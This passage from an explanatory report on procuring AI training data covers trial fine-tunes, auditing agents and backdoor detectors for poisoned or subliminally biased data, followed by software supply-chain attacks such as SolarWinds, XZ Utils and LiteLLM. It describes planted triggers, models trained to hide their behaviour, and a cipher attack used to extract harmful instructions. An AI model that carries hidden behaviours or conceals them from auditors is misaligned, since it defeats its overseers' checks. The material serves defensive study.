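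SALVE identified the right animal from the number lists in 18 of 20 runs. The average loss was 0.516 with the model's default prompt and 0.410 with the real instruction. SALVE's prompts reduced it to 0.437, closing about three-quarters of the gap. SALVE also worked on datasets that had failed to change a student model, so a buyer could use it to detect a trait before a new training method brought it out. When the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the point where the student's behaviour began to change.

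It also found the hidden theme in the selected preference data for almost all of the five models, in at least one of three runs. On randomly chosen data, it nearly always returned something generic. It was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, which is a closer parallel to an inherited trait than an instruction is. The prompts it recovers can also contain made-up details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one recovered from the flattery data. The buyer needs access to a model's weights to run it, and a clean result doesn't prove that the data is safe.

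Before combining data from several sources, the buyer should remove features that identify the source, such as a subcontractor's standard opening line. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. The subcontractor's name and the row's identifier belong in the provenance record, not in the training text. Rewriting all the answers may also weaken a signal, but the rewriting model becomes another teacher and may introduce legal errors.

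For the machine-drafted half of the hypothetical purchase, the developer could avoid some of these problems by buying only the questions and the reviewers' corrections, and generating the drafts itself with a model and system prompt it chose. Nobody could then slip a sentence into the system prompt without access to the developer's systems. The data would still carry the teacher model's traits and anything the reviewers added, so the developer would still need to test a model trained on it.

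## Trial fine-tuning and records for later recall

A buyer can look for faults that are invisible in the data by running a trial fine-tune, which means training a disposable model on the dataset and examining it before using the data for the real model. The testers don't have to recognise a bad row, but they do have to ask the model questions that would reveal the fault.

### Running the trial

The developer first puts the lot in storage that its production training runs can't read. It then trains a copy of the model it intends to use on the lot, with the same method, settings and system prompt as the real run. Subliminal learning is sensitive to the model and to each of these choices, so a trial on a smaller or cheaper model could make unsafe data look safe.

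Next, the developer trains a second copy, the control, on data it trusts for the same task. Testers ask both models the same questions, without knowing which is which, and look for differences. The questions should cover the legal work, ordinary conversation and any habits the teacher model is known to have. Some should reuse names and phrases from the lot's prompts, since one could be a trigger.

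Detecting a small difference takes many answers. If the control flatters the user in 10% of its answers and the trial model does so in 15%, the testers need about 680 answers from each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Those answers should come from several hundred different questions, because repeated answers to one question tend to be alike. Testing 40 habits at the usual 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms per lot even if the data were perfect. The developer should therefore repeat any suspicious result with fresh questions and a newly trained copy before accusing the vendor.

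If the difference persists, the developer holds back the lot and looks for a cause in the rows and the provenance record. The contract has to leave time for this before the acceptance deadline.

### Why the control matters

Even sound data changes a model in unintended ways. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports that training a model for one task alters its decisions on unrelated inputs. These side effects carried enough information that a second model with the same ancestor, trained on 5,664 of the first model's one-word answers, scored 5.34 percentage points higher on a coding test than its control. A difference between the trial model and the base model therefore doesn't prove that the data is faulty.

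*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the base model can be a misleading comparison. The open model Qwen3-14B named New York as its favourite place 75.8% of the time before fine-tuning, 3.4% after training on data from a teacher model with a hidden preference for New York, and 0.8% after training on ordinary data. The biased data slightly raised the preference compared with the ordinary data, though a comparison with the base model alone would suggest that it had lowered it.

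If the developer's own lawyers wrote 1,000 trusted pairs for the control, at 15 minutes each and $400 an hour, the pairs would cost $100,000. A cheaper control uses the questions from the lot with answers from a different model. Those answers reflect that model's tendencies, so a difference could come from either the lot or the control. A second control with answers from a third model would help to show which. The developer shouldn't build the control from the vendor's earlier lots, because the comparison wouldn't reveal a fault common to all of them.

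### What the tests can detect

The simplest test is to ask the model a fixed list of questions. This requires no access to the model's weights, but it can reveal only what the questions cover. An automated auditing agent, a language model that plans its own investigation, can adapt its questions to the data.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an auditing agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent could read the training data, question the model as it was before and after training, run a set of 330 harmful requests and write code. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless datasets, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless models. It caught 19.4% with only the harmful requests and 1.4% with only free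 questioning.

The agent did better with the data because it could use the examples to decide what to ask. One attack had taught the model a cipher. The agent read three examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask for bomb-making instructions. The fine-tuned model answered in the same cipher, while the original model could not decode the request. All eight attacks were meant to produce harmful replies, though, and an agent may be worse at noticing a mild habit such as flattery.

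If these rates held for purchased lots and 1% of lots had a hidden defect, about 36% of the lots the agent flagged would be defective, so a flag is a reason to investigate. A pass would lower the chance of a defect from 1% to 0.4%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a harder problem: naming a model's hidden behaviour without seeing the training data. The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and each trained not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the model included the right answer among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continued as plain text.

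Another tool had the target write the user's side of the conversation. One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When prompted to play the user, it invented users from Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A developer could use this method on a trial model to look for triggers.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned from example conversations, which are closer to what a data buyer receives, were harder to audit than models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. When the conversation-trained models had also received the stronger training against confession, agents succeeded in only 22.2% of runs, averaged over all the tools. A buyer may do better, because an inherited trait normally comes without training to hide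 it. Direct questions exposed some of the Phantom Transfer models, for instance. Both studies also used agents much weaker than the best current models. But AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, compare a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its base model. They poisoned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that each would insert particular content, such as a name, whenever it did one kind of task. Each training set had 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method first gives both models the same text from 141 kinds of task and measures how far their predictions for the next token diverge:

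$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{tuned}} + p_{\text{base}})$$

The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For the three tasks with the largest divergence, the method then samples answers from both models and looks for new words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

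The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. It found 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content into at least 60% of answers, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the method judged 100 of the 108 models clean. A developer using it on the legal assistant would have to list nearly everything customers might ask for. The method might then find a model that kept recommending one law firm, but it would probably miss flattery, which can be worded in many ways.

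Output probabilities alone put the poisoned task among the top three for 73 of the 108 models. Comparing internal activations with those of the base model did so for only 25 or 29, depending on which activations the researchers used. When the researchers also compared activations with those of clean fine-tuned models, including one trained on the same task, the method identified the right task every time. But in a small follow-up test, the task ranked just as high in clean models that had been trained on it, so the activations showed what a model had been taught but not whether that training was harmful.

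IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, spent several years researching how to detect backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has other clean and poisoned models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. This takes far more computing but scaled better to larger models.

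Both approaches had trouble with false alarms, because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like planted triggers. Weak backdoors were also sometimes harder to detect. Four detectors perfectly separated poisoned language models from clean ones when the triggers nearly always worked, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In another round, on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a detector's score on strong backdoors applies to weak ones.

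A developer could also try to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it. Wang and colleagues average a model's activations over the dataset and add the result to the same model's activations while it answers test questions. For data with a hidden preference for pandas, they predicted that the model would choose pandas 25.8% of the time, and the trained model did so 30.0% of the time. But for Ronald Reagan they predicted 22.0%, and the trained model chose him 98.4% of the time. For New York they predicted a rise, but training caused a steep fall. They also chose the adjustment strength that gave the best result, which a buyer can't do without knowing how the trained model behaves. They left datasets that mix biased and normal rows for later work.

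Prediction took about 7 minutes on one GPU for the panda data, while the training run took 42 minutes. At $3 an hour, predicting instead of training saves less than $2. That is too little to justify skipping the trial for a model of this size, though the saving could matter for a much larger one.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted how a model would change when trained on preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts, and looked for features that were more common in the better answers. Across the whole dataset, their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the trained model's features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For behaviours tied to one kind of prompt, the figure was 58%,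 partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method found faults in Dolci, a widely used open dataset. Some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and others rewarded going along with speculative ideas about physics. Training on Dolci did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The legal answers aren't preference pairs, but the buyer could create some by pairing each corrected answer with the machine's raw draft and marking the corrected one as better. If the reviewers had been slanting answers in the business owner's favour, that comparison might show it.

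| Test | Access needed | Reported cost | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful requests | Ability to question the model | 330 requests | Egler and colleagues: 19.4% of attacks at 1% false alarms |
| Auditing agent | Ability to question the models, and preferably the data | About 25,000 tokens of investigation per run in AuditBench | Egler and colleagues: 56.2% at 1% false alarms; Sheshadri and colleagues: 35.5% to 58.0%, false alarms not measured |
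| Output comparison | Token probabilities from both models | About 2.3 GPU-minutes per task to sample one model's answers | Sun and colleagues: 56 of 108 models, with 1 of 30 clean models flagged |
| Activation comparison | Weights of both models | Not given | Sun and colleagues: right task in the top three for 25 to 29 of 108 models, or all 108 with clean controls |
| Prediction from the data | Data and the model's weights | About 7 to 12 GPU-minutes for Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues: right direction for 3 of 4 preferences on Qwen3-14B; Bhalla and colleagues: $R^2$ of 0.9 overall, 0.58 for particular prompts |

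These percentages measure different things, so buyers can't use the table to rank the tests. Buyers can sensibly start with the questions that take the least effort, then give an agent the data and both models, and then compare outputs on the tasks that matter most to customers.

### Reducing inherited traits

A developer can also try to keep a trait out of the final model without first finding it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that independent vendors will teach the same skill but have different faults. They train one model on each vendor's data and have the models jointly write new answers, one token at a time. They then train a fresh student on those answers. In the simplest version, the score of a possible next token $v$ in context $c$ is the lowest probability that any model gives it:

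$$s(v \mid c) = \min_i \pi_i(v \mid c)$$

Suppose the answer so far ends "you must give notice of", and the only candidates for the next word are "four" and "two". One vendor's model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another's gives 0.95 and 0.05. The lowest probability is 0.6 for "four" and 0.05 for "two", so after rescaling them to add up to 1, "four" has a probability of about 92%. A second version starts from the base model's probability and changes it only if all the models have moved it in the same direction.

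With two sources that had hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, the second version kept the skill both taught, ending answers with a joke, in 86% of cases, while the excess animal preference was only 0.55 percentage points. In a test on medical advice, it kept the rate of bad answers between 2.5% and 5% even when three of the four models had trained on bad advice, because the fourth alone could block the change.

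Requiring every source to agree can remove behavior the buyer wants. When one of four sources didn't teach the joke, the simplest version of the method lost it. Requiring only three of the four to agree brought it back, but the same rule on the medical data let through 36 bad answers out of 80 when three sources were bad. If only one vendor's lawyers knew an unusual rule about seasonal staff, the consensus could discard it. Three vendors that all drafted with the same teacher model wouldn't be independent. The experiments didn't include data from separately hired vendors.

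Inoculation prompting is cheaper. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "flatter the user", and removes it when the model goes into use. The model can then learn to flatter when instructed rather than as a general habit. Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked on traits they had planted in 5% of the data, such as overconfidence and frequent mentions of goblins. It did not consistently help restore the safeguards that Dolci had weakened, where subtracting a penalty from the training reward worked best. None of their methods did much to reduce general flattery, which was already high before they trained on the preference data. If a developer's control model shows the same habit, rejecting the lot won't fix it.

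Inoculation also requires the developer to know the trait. In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, offered a way round this. They have one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. The skills in those datasets vary, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

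$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ reduces the influence of whatever differs from task to task. The researchers estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on a tenth. In the tests they report, some setting eliminated the animal preference while preserving performance on the task. Moving the weights much too far along the same line made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so someone who didn't know what to look for could notice the trait.

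This wouldn't work well on the ten lots of legal answers. They all teach the same skill, so the most consistent change would probably be the legal skill itself. The developer would also need the subcontractor's teacher to produce summaries, code and number lists with the same system prompt. The experiments tested only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion parameters. They didn't test backdoors, which may not affect every dataset in the same way.

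### One lot or the whole pool

In the hypothetical purchase, the developer can run a trial on each lot as it arrives or wait and train on all 50,000 pairs together. Suppose training on one lot costs $200, testing a model costs $300, and the engineer's time costs $1,000 per comparison. The control trains for as many steps as the model it is compared with.

| Plan | Training | Tests and review | Control | Total |
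|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lot separately | $2,000 | $13,000 | $500 | $15,500 |
| The pool | $2,000 | $1,300 | $2,300 | $5,600 |
| Both | $4,000 | $14,300 | $2,800 | $21,100 |

Testing each lot in a separate trial shows which one is at fault, and the developer can reject it before paying. But separate trials would miss a backdoor that appears only when the model also trains on clean data that provides a contrast, as in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues. They could also miss 250 poisoned rows spread evenly across ten lots, since each lot would contain only 25.

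A trial on the pool covers both of those cases, but nine good lots may dilute a preference carried by the tenth. That matters less if the production model will train on the same mixture, because the preference will be diluted there too, but it still matters if another team later uses the tenth lot alone. If the production run will add other vendors' data, the pooled trial should include it.

Running both trials costs about 1% of the purchase price. In the earlier warranty example, the expected loss from a hidden defect was $100,000. Trials that caught 56% of such defects would save $56,000. That would justify spending $21,100 on them, but not $100,000 on a control written by lawyers unless the developer could reuse it. The pooled trial comes too late to reject the first nine lots in the ordinary way, but the contract could make release of the final 10% of the price depend on its result.

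### Records for a recall

Some faults will get past the checks, and the developer will then need to know which models were trained on which lots. Food companies keep lot numbers for the same reason. For each training run, the developer should record the exact base model, the lots and their hashes, the rows that filters removed, the order of the data, the settings and the saved checkpoints. The record should also list the products that use the fine-tuned model and any later models trained on its outputs.

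A developer that keeps no such record can't easily reconstruct it from the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 2 trained with and without certain documents. After further training, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents correctly flagged fewer than 5% of those that had appeared once in training. Averaging results over 5,000 rows might show more reliably whether an entire lot was used, but the developer would still need a copy of the rows to test.

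That copy costs little to store, since the whole purchase would probably fit on a phone. It should be the exact data used in training, kept where the training staff can't change it. If someone withdraws consent, the developer may have to delete their rows from the copy too. The developer can usually keep the row numbers, so it can still tell which training runs used the deleted rows.

Checkpoints are larger, at about 140 gigabytes each for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, so ten need 1.4 terabytes. They are useful only if some predate the bad data. Developers usually shuffle all the lots, so every checkpoint after the first few minutes of training reflects a little data from each. Training on the lots in sequence would allow a partial rollback, but the most recent data may then have too much influence on the model. For most developers, the most important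 checkpoint to keep is the one from just before training on the purchased data.

The developer also needs a named contact at the vendor who can act on a problem reported by row number, and a second contact outside the production team in case that team is the source of the problem. The vendor needs a contact address at the developer where it can send warnings about problems first reported by another customer.

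### From alarm to retraining

Suppose the legal assistant has been on sale for five months when a customer complains that it keeps recommending the same employment consultancy. The support team finds that the name appears only when people ask for a dismissal letter. Engineers request 200 such letters from the assistant and 200 from the saved control. The consultancy appears in 84 of the assistant's letters and none of the control's. The developer restores the previous version of the assistant that afternoon.

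The run record shows that the model was trained on all ten lots. A search of the stored copy finds the consultancy in 60 rows of lot 7 and nowhere else. The acceptance sample of 200 pairs had probably included two or three of those rows, but the letters were legally correct and a recommendation looked harmless. The trial on lot 7 did not catch the problem because nobody had put dismissal letters on the list of tasks.

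If there had been no name to search for, the developer could have trained ten models, each leaving out one lot, for $1,800 each. Repeatedly halving the set of suspect lots would have cost at most $4,000, but the behaviour might have vanished when the mixture changed, sending the search in the wrong direction. Leaving out one lot at a time changes the mixture less, but it can fail if two lots have the same fault.

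To test whether the 60 rows containing the name in lot 7 caused the behaviour, the engineers train one model without those rows and another without 60 randomly chosen dismissal letters. Only the second model recommends the consultancy. The engineers save the evidence, including the vendor's signed hashes, and then send the vendor the row numbers. The edit history shows that one reviewer added the name to all 60 letters and worked on 900 pairs across lots 5 to 8. The vendor suspends the reviewer's account, preserves the logs and warns two other customers who received that reviewer's work.

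The developer goes back to the checkpoint from before the purchase rather than trying to train the habit out of the existing model, because Reese and colleagues regard complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. It retrains without any of the 900 pairs, since the reviewer may have made less obvious changes to the other 840. The warranty determines who pays for the retraining. The developer then repeats the earlier tests on the new model, with dismissal letters added.

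The run record also lists a smaller model for phones, which another team had trained on the assistant's answers three months earlier. That team had filtered company names out of the training data, so the consultancy doesn't appear in it, but the smaller model shares a base with the assistant and could have inherited the preference anyway. The developer withdraws the smaller model too, and has the retrained assistant write new answers for training its replacement.

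## Lessons from software procurement

Software buyers also need to know which of their products contain a part that turns out to be bad, and most programs consist largely of code that other people wrote. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects typical of those behind AI systems. The projects name 4,664 direct dependencies (packages they need in order to run), and those packages need others, for a total of 11,508. Nobody has time to read all of the roughly 392 million lines of code, so buyers rely on evidence of where the software came from and how its maker built it.

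### What each tool proves

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. Under this guidance, each entry should give the component's producer, name, version, licence and hash, and show which other components it includes. If a fact is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The list helps customers respond to known flaws, but it does not show whether a component's maker has hidden something in it.

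A signed release, like a signed dataset, shows only that someone with the maker's private key approved exactly these files.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for grading the evidence about a build, the automated process that turns source code into the program customers install. Its *Build* page defines four levels.

| Level | What the maker provides | Protection |
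|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how it built the package | Catches honest mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates each build and keeps the signing keys away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

Even at level 3, the customer has to trust the build service. Reproducible builds reduce that need. If the same source code and build environment always produce an identical file, an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering. A match proves that the program corresponds to its source code, but the source code may itself be malicious.

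The weakest tool is an attestation, a supplier's signed statement that it follows certain practices, such as keeping its build systems separate from its office network. It resembles a warranty, and a supplier that doesn't know about an intruder can sign it in good faith.

### The US attestation form

President Biden ordered federal agencies to improve software security in May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack described below. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to collect attestations from their software suppliers, and the White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. In January 2025, days before he left office, Biden tried to strengthen the system with an order that would have written the form into the federal procurement rules.

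President Trump's administration first dropped that plan and later the requirement itself. His June 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), deleted parts of Biden's order but kept the work on guidance for secure development. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry saw the retreat as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

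On January 23, 2026, OMB's director withdrew the requirement. His memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), gave three reasons: the process was "unproven and burdensome" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security; it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs; and it neglected insecure hardware. The memo includes no figures on what the form cost or whether it prevented any breaches.

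Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the industry group he directs, did not find the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework. He adds that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the whole framework. A former Biden official told CyberScoop in *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* that the withdrawal was the administration's first major step back on cybersecurity policy.

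Lipner's point suggests that if good suppliers can sign easily, the form helps an agency only when bad suppliers refuse to sign or fear the consequences of lying. He also mentions that a mature programme produces evidence as it goes along. A data buyer should ask for such evidence, including edit logs and access records, because a careless vendor will find it harder to supply than a signature.

Agencies may still use the form and write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials (SBOM) on request. They must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security requirements. CISA's guidance encourages buyers to request SBOMs but doesn't oblige anyone to provide them.

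### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, whoever the customer is. A manufacturer must assess the security risks, ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It must also exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers, including free open-source ones.

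The manufacturer has to keep a software bill of materials (SBOM) in its technical documentation. The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, whereas CISA wants indirect ones too. Regulators can ask to see it, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it.

As adopted, the Act set reporting duties to start on September 11, 2026 and most other duties on December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. The same deadlines apply to a severe incident affecting the product's security. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The US form, by contrast, was only a condition of selling to the government.

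A training dataset sold by itself probably falls outside the Act, which defines software as computer code. A data buyer who wants similar protection has to write it into the contract. If the vendor says that 48 hours is too short for a notice of unauthorised access, the buyer can cite the 24-hour deadline as a precedent.

### Three attacks

In 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas software company, sent customers updates to its network management program, Orion, that contained a backdoor giving intruders access to the customers' systems. The updates carried SolarWinds' own digital signature. CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated, found malware on the company's build server. When an Orion build started, the malware replaced one source file with an altered version, then restored the original afterwards. The backdoor was never in SolarWinds' source code repository, so the developers could not have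 found it by reviewing the code there.

The control protecting the build failed. An outsider who rebuilt Orion from the clean source would have got a different file, but outsiders didn't have the source because Orion was a commercial product. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates. One of them, the security firm FireEye, discovered the attack in December 2020, about nine months after the first bad update, while investigating a theft of its own tools. Its staff had noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

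XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, had one overworked maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan used that position, without any break-in, to release two versions with a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on a server through its remote login program.

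The project had trusted the wrong person, and signatures couldn't expose the backdoor because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files that nobody had reason to read. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but such packages often contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so a difference was normal. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the package would have reproduced the backdoor.

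Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident about five weeks after the first compromised release. He had noticed that logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the compromised versions into their stable releases.

The third attack hit LiteLLM in October 2026, seven months after the one that reached Mercor. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), a detailed account from inside the company, traces it to a file that someone published by mistake on May 27. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

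An attacker used it 136 days later, on October 10. The tool held an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of the whole account, although the tool only needed permission to propose changes. The attacker used the token to steal two engineers' tokens and to try to make the release system fetch code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

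A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's official pipeline then built and signed the infected version. A build record naming the source repository might have exposed the switch, but only to users who knew which repository to expect and checked. The malware collected passwords and access keys and ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

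The company learned of the problem about 80 minutes after publication, though Wang doesn't explain what alerted it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

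Data vendors can make the same mistakes. After any leak, the buyer should ask for a list of the exposed keys and when the vendor cancelled each one. The buyer should also ask who can suspend the approval rules, since requiring two approvals doesn't help if one thief can control both accounts.

A poisoned dataset would probably be harder to discover than any of these three. FireEye and Freund noticed side effects, which software backdoors usually have because they must contact a server, open a login or use processor time. A model with a backdoor does almost exactly the same amount of computing as a clean one, so it wouldn't cause a half-second delay like the one Freund noticed.

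### Trusting trust

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the closest parallel to a hidden signal. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use an older copy to compile the new one.

Thompson first added a rule to the compiler that inserted a secret password whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this rule, so he added a second rule that inserted both rules into any compiler it translated. He compiled this version once and then deleted both rules from the source. The compiled program still contained the rules and passed them to every compiler it built.

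In subliminal learning, the teacher model is like the altered compiler, and its answers look as clean as Thompson's source. A student trained on those answers can acquire the teacher's trait, and might pass it on if it writes data for another model. The parallel is limited because Thompson planted an exact rule that worked every time, while a teacher may pass on a trait by accident and often doesn't pass it on at all.

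In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a reply to Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler $A$, its source code $s$ and the second compiler $T$, and write $T(s)$ for the program that $T$ produces from $s$. The test is

$$C_1 = T(s), \qquad C_2 = C_1(s), \qquad C_2 \stackrel{?}{=} A$$

$T$ and $A$ translate code differently, so $C_1$ won't be the same file as $A$. But if both compilers translate code faithfully, $C_1$ and $A$ implement the same source code and should behave alike. Compiling $s$ with $C_1$ should therefore produce a file, $C_2$, that is identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's rules, $C_2$ will lack them and the two files will differ.

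The test assumes that compiling is deterministic and that an honest $A$ would reproduce itself from $s$. $T$ can have faults, even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation in the same way. Wheeler later used the method to confirm that a version of the widely used compiler GCC matched its source, and to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

A buyer can apply the same idea of an independent second source by running a trial fine-tune with a control trained on a different teacher model's answers. But two teacher models that haven't been tampered with will still word their answers differently, so the buyer has to compare the student models' behaviour instead of looking for identical files. Independence is also harder to establish for models than for compilers because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In the Phantom Transfer experiments,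 hidden preferences passed from one company's model to another's.

### What carries over to datasets

Component lists also work well for datasets. An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may omit a dataset entirely, since CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code. The G7's AI version has entries for datasets, and its entry for a model can name any other models whose output was used to train it, a process called distillation. According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the dataset entries also cover the tools used to create or change the data. If researchers find a hidden trait in a teacher model, a developer with such a list can quickly identify the affected models. CISA's rule on missing facts is also worth copying, because a subcontractor that refuses to name its teacher model is a different problem from one that never recorded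 the name.

Vendors can sign datasets as they sign software, but in both cases a malicious file can carry a valid signature. SolarWinds and LiteLLM both signed malicious files through their normal process. This is another reason to hash the original submissions early. The vendor should also keep the signing key away from the people and programs that edit the data.

Rebuilding from source mostly doesn't carry over from software procurement. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that it fails for trained models because small differences in the order and rounding of calculations add up, so two identical training runs produce different weights. They suggest checking the deterministic steps with hashes and relying on records for the rest. The same approach works for the hypothetical purchase of legal answers.

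| Step | Can someone repeat it exactly? | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer writes an answer | No | Original submission and work log |
| A teacher model drafts an answer | Only with a complete log and control of the software | Repeat the request, or score the saved reply |
| A reviewer corrects the draft | No | Version history |
| The vendor merges, filters and formats the rows | Yes, if it saved the software and settings | Repeat the step and compare hashes |

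The last row offers some protection against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. An auditor takes the reviewed answers for one lot, runs the vendor's merging and filtering software on them, and compares the hashes of 5,000 resulting rows with those of the delivered rows. Any mismatch needs an explanation, since someone may have altered the row after review. The test costs very little, but it won't catch a reviewer who behaves like Jia Tan and plants bad text while doing the vendor's review work.

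A lawyer who answers the same question again a month later will choose different words, so a rerun proves nothing. Reruns are more promising with models. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but even with that randomness off, its answer can depend on which other requests the computer is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab put one question to an open model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that other requests couldn't affect the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical.

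A subcontractor running an open model could make its drafts repeatable by using deterministic software and logging the exact weights, the full instruction, the settings and any random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). The buyer could then rerun 200 drafts and expect exact matches. If the subcontractor had secretly added a sentence to the instruction, at least some of the drafts would probably differ. Drafts from a commercial model are much harder to repeat because the provider controls the software.

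If exact repetition is impossible but the buyer has the model's weights, it can generate new replies with the recorded instruction and compare their average loss, a measure of predictability, with that of the saved replies. The teacher's hidden instruction produced a measurable difference of this kind in the number lists that Hu and colleagues studied, though the difference may be smaller in long legal answers. Neither check would detect a trait that the teacher acquired in its own training, because both use the same teacher, which would reproduce the trait.

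## Lessons from food procurement

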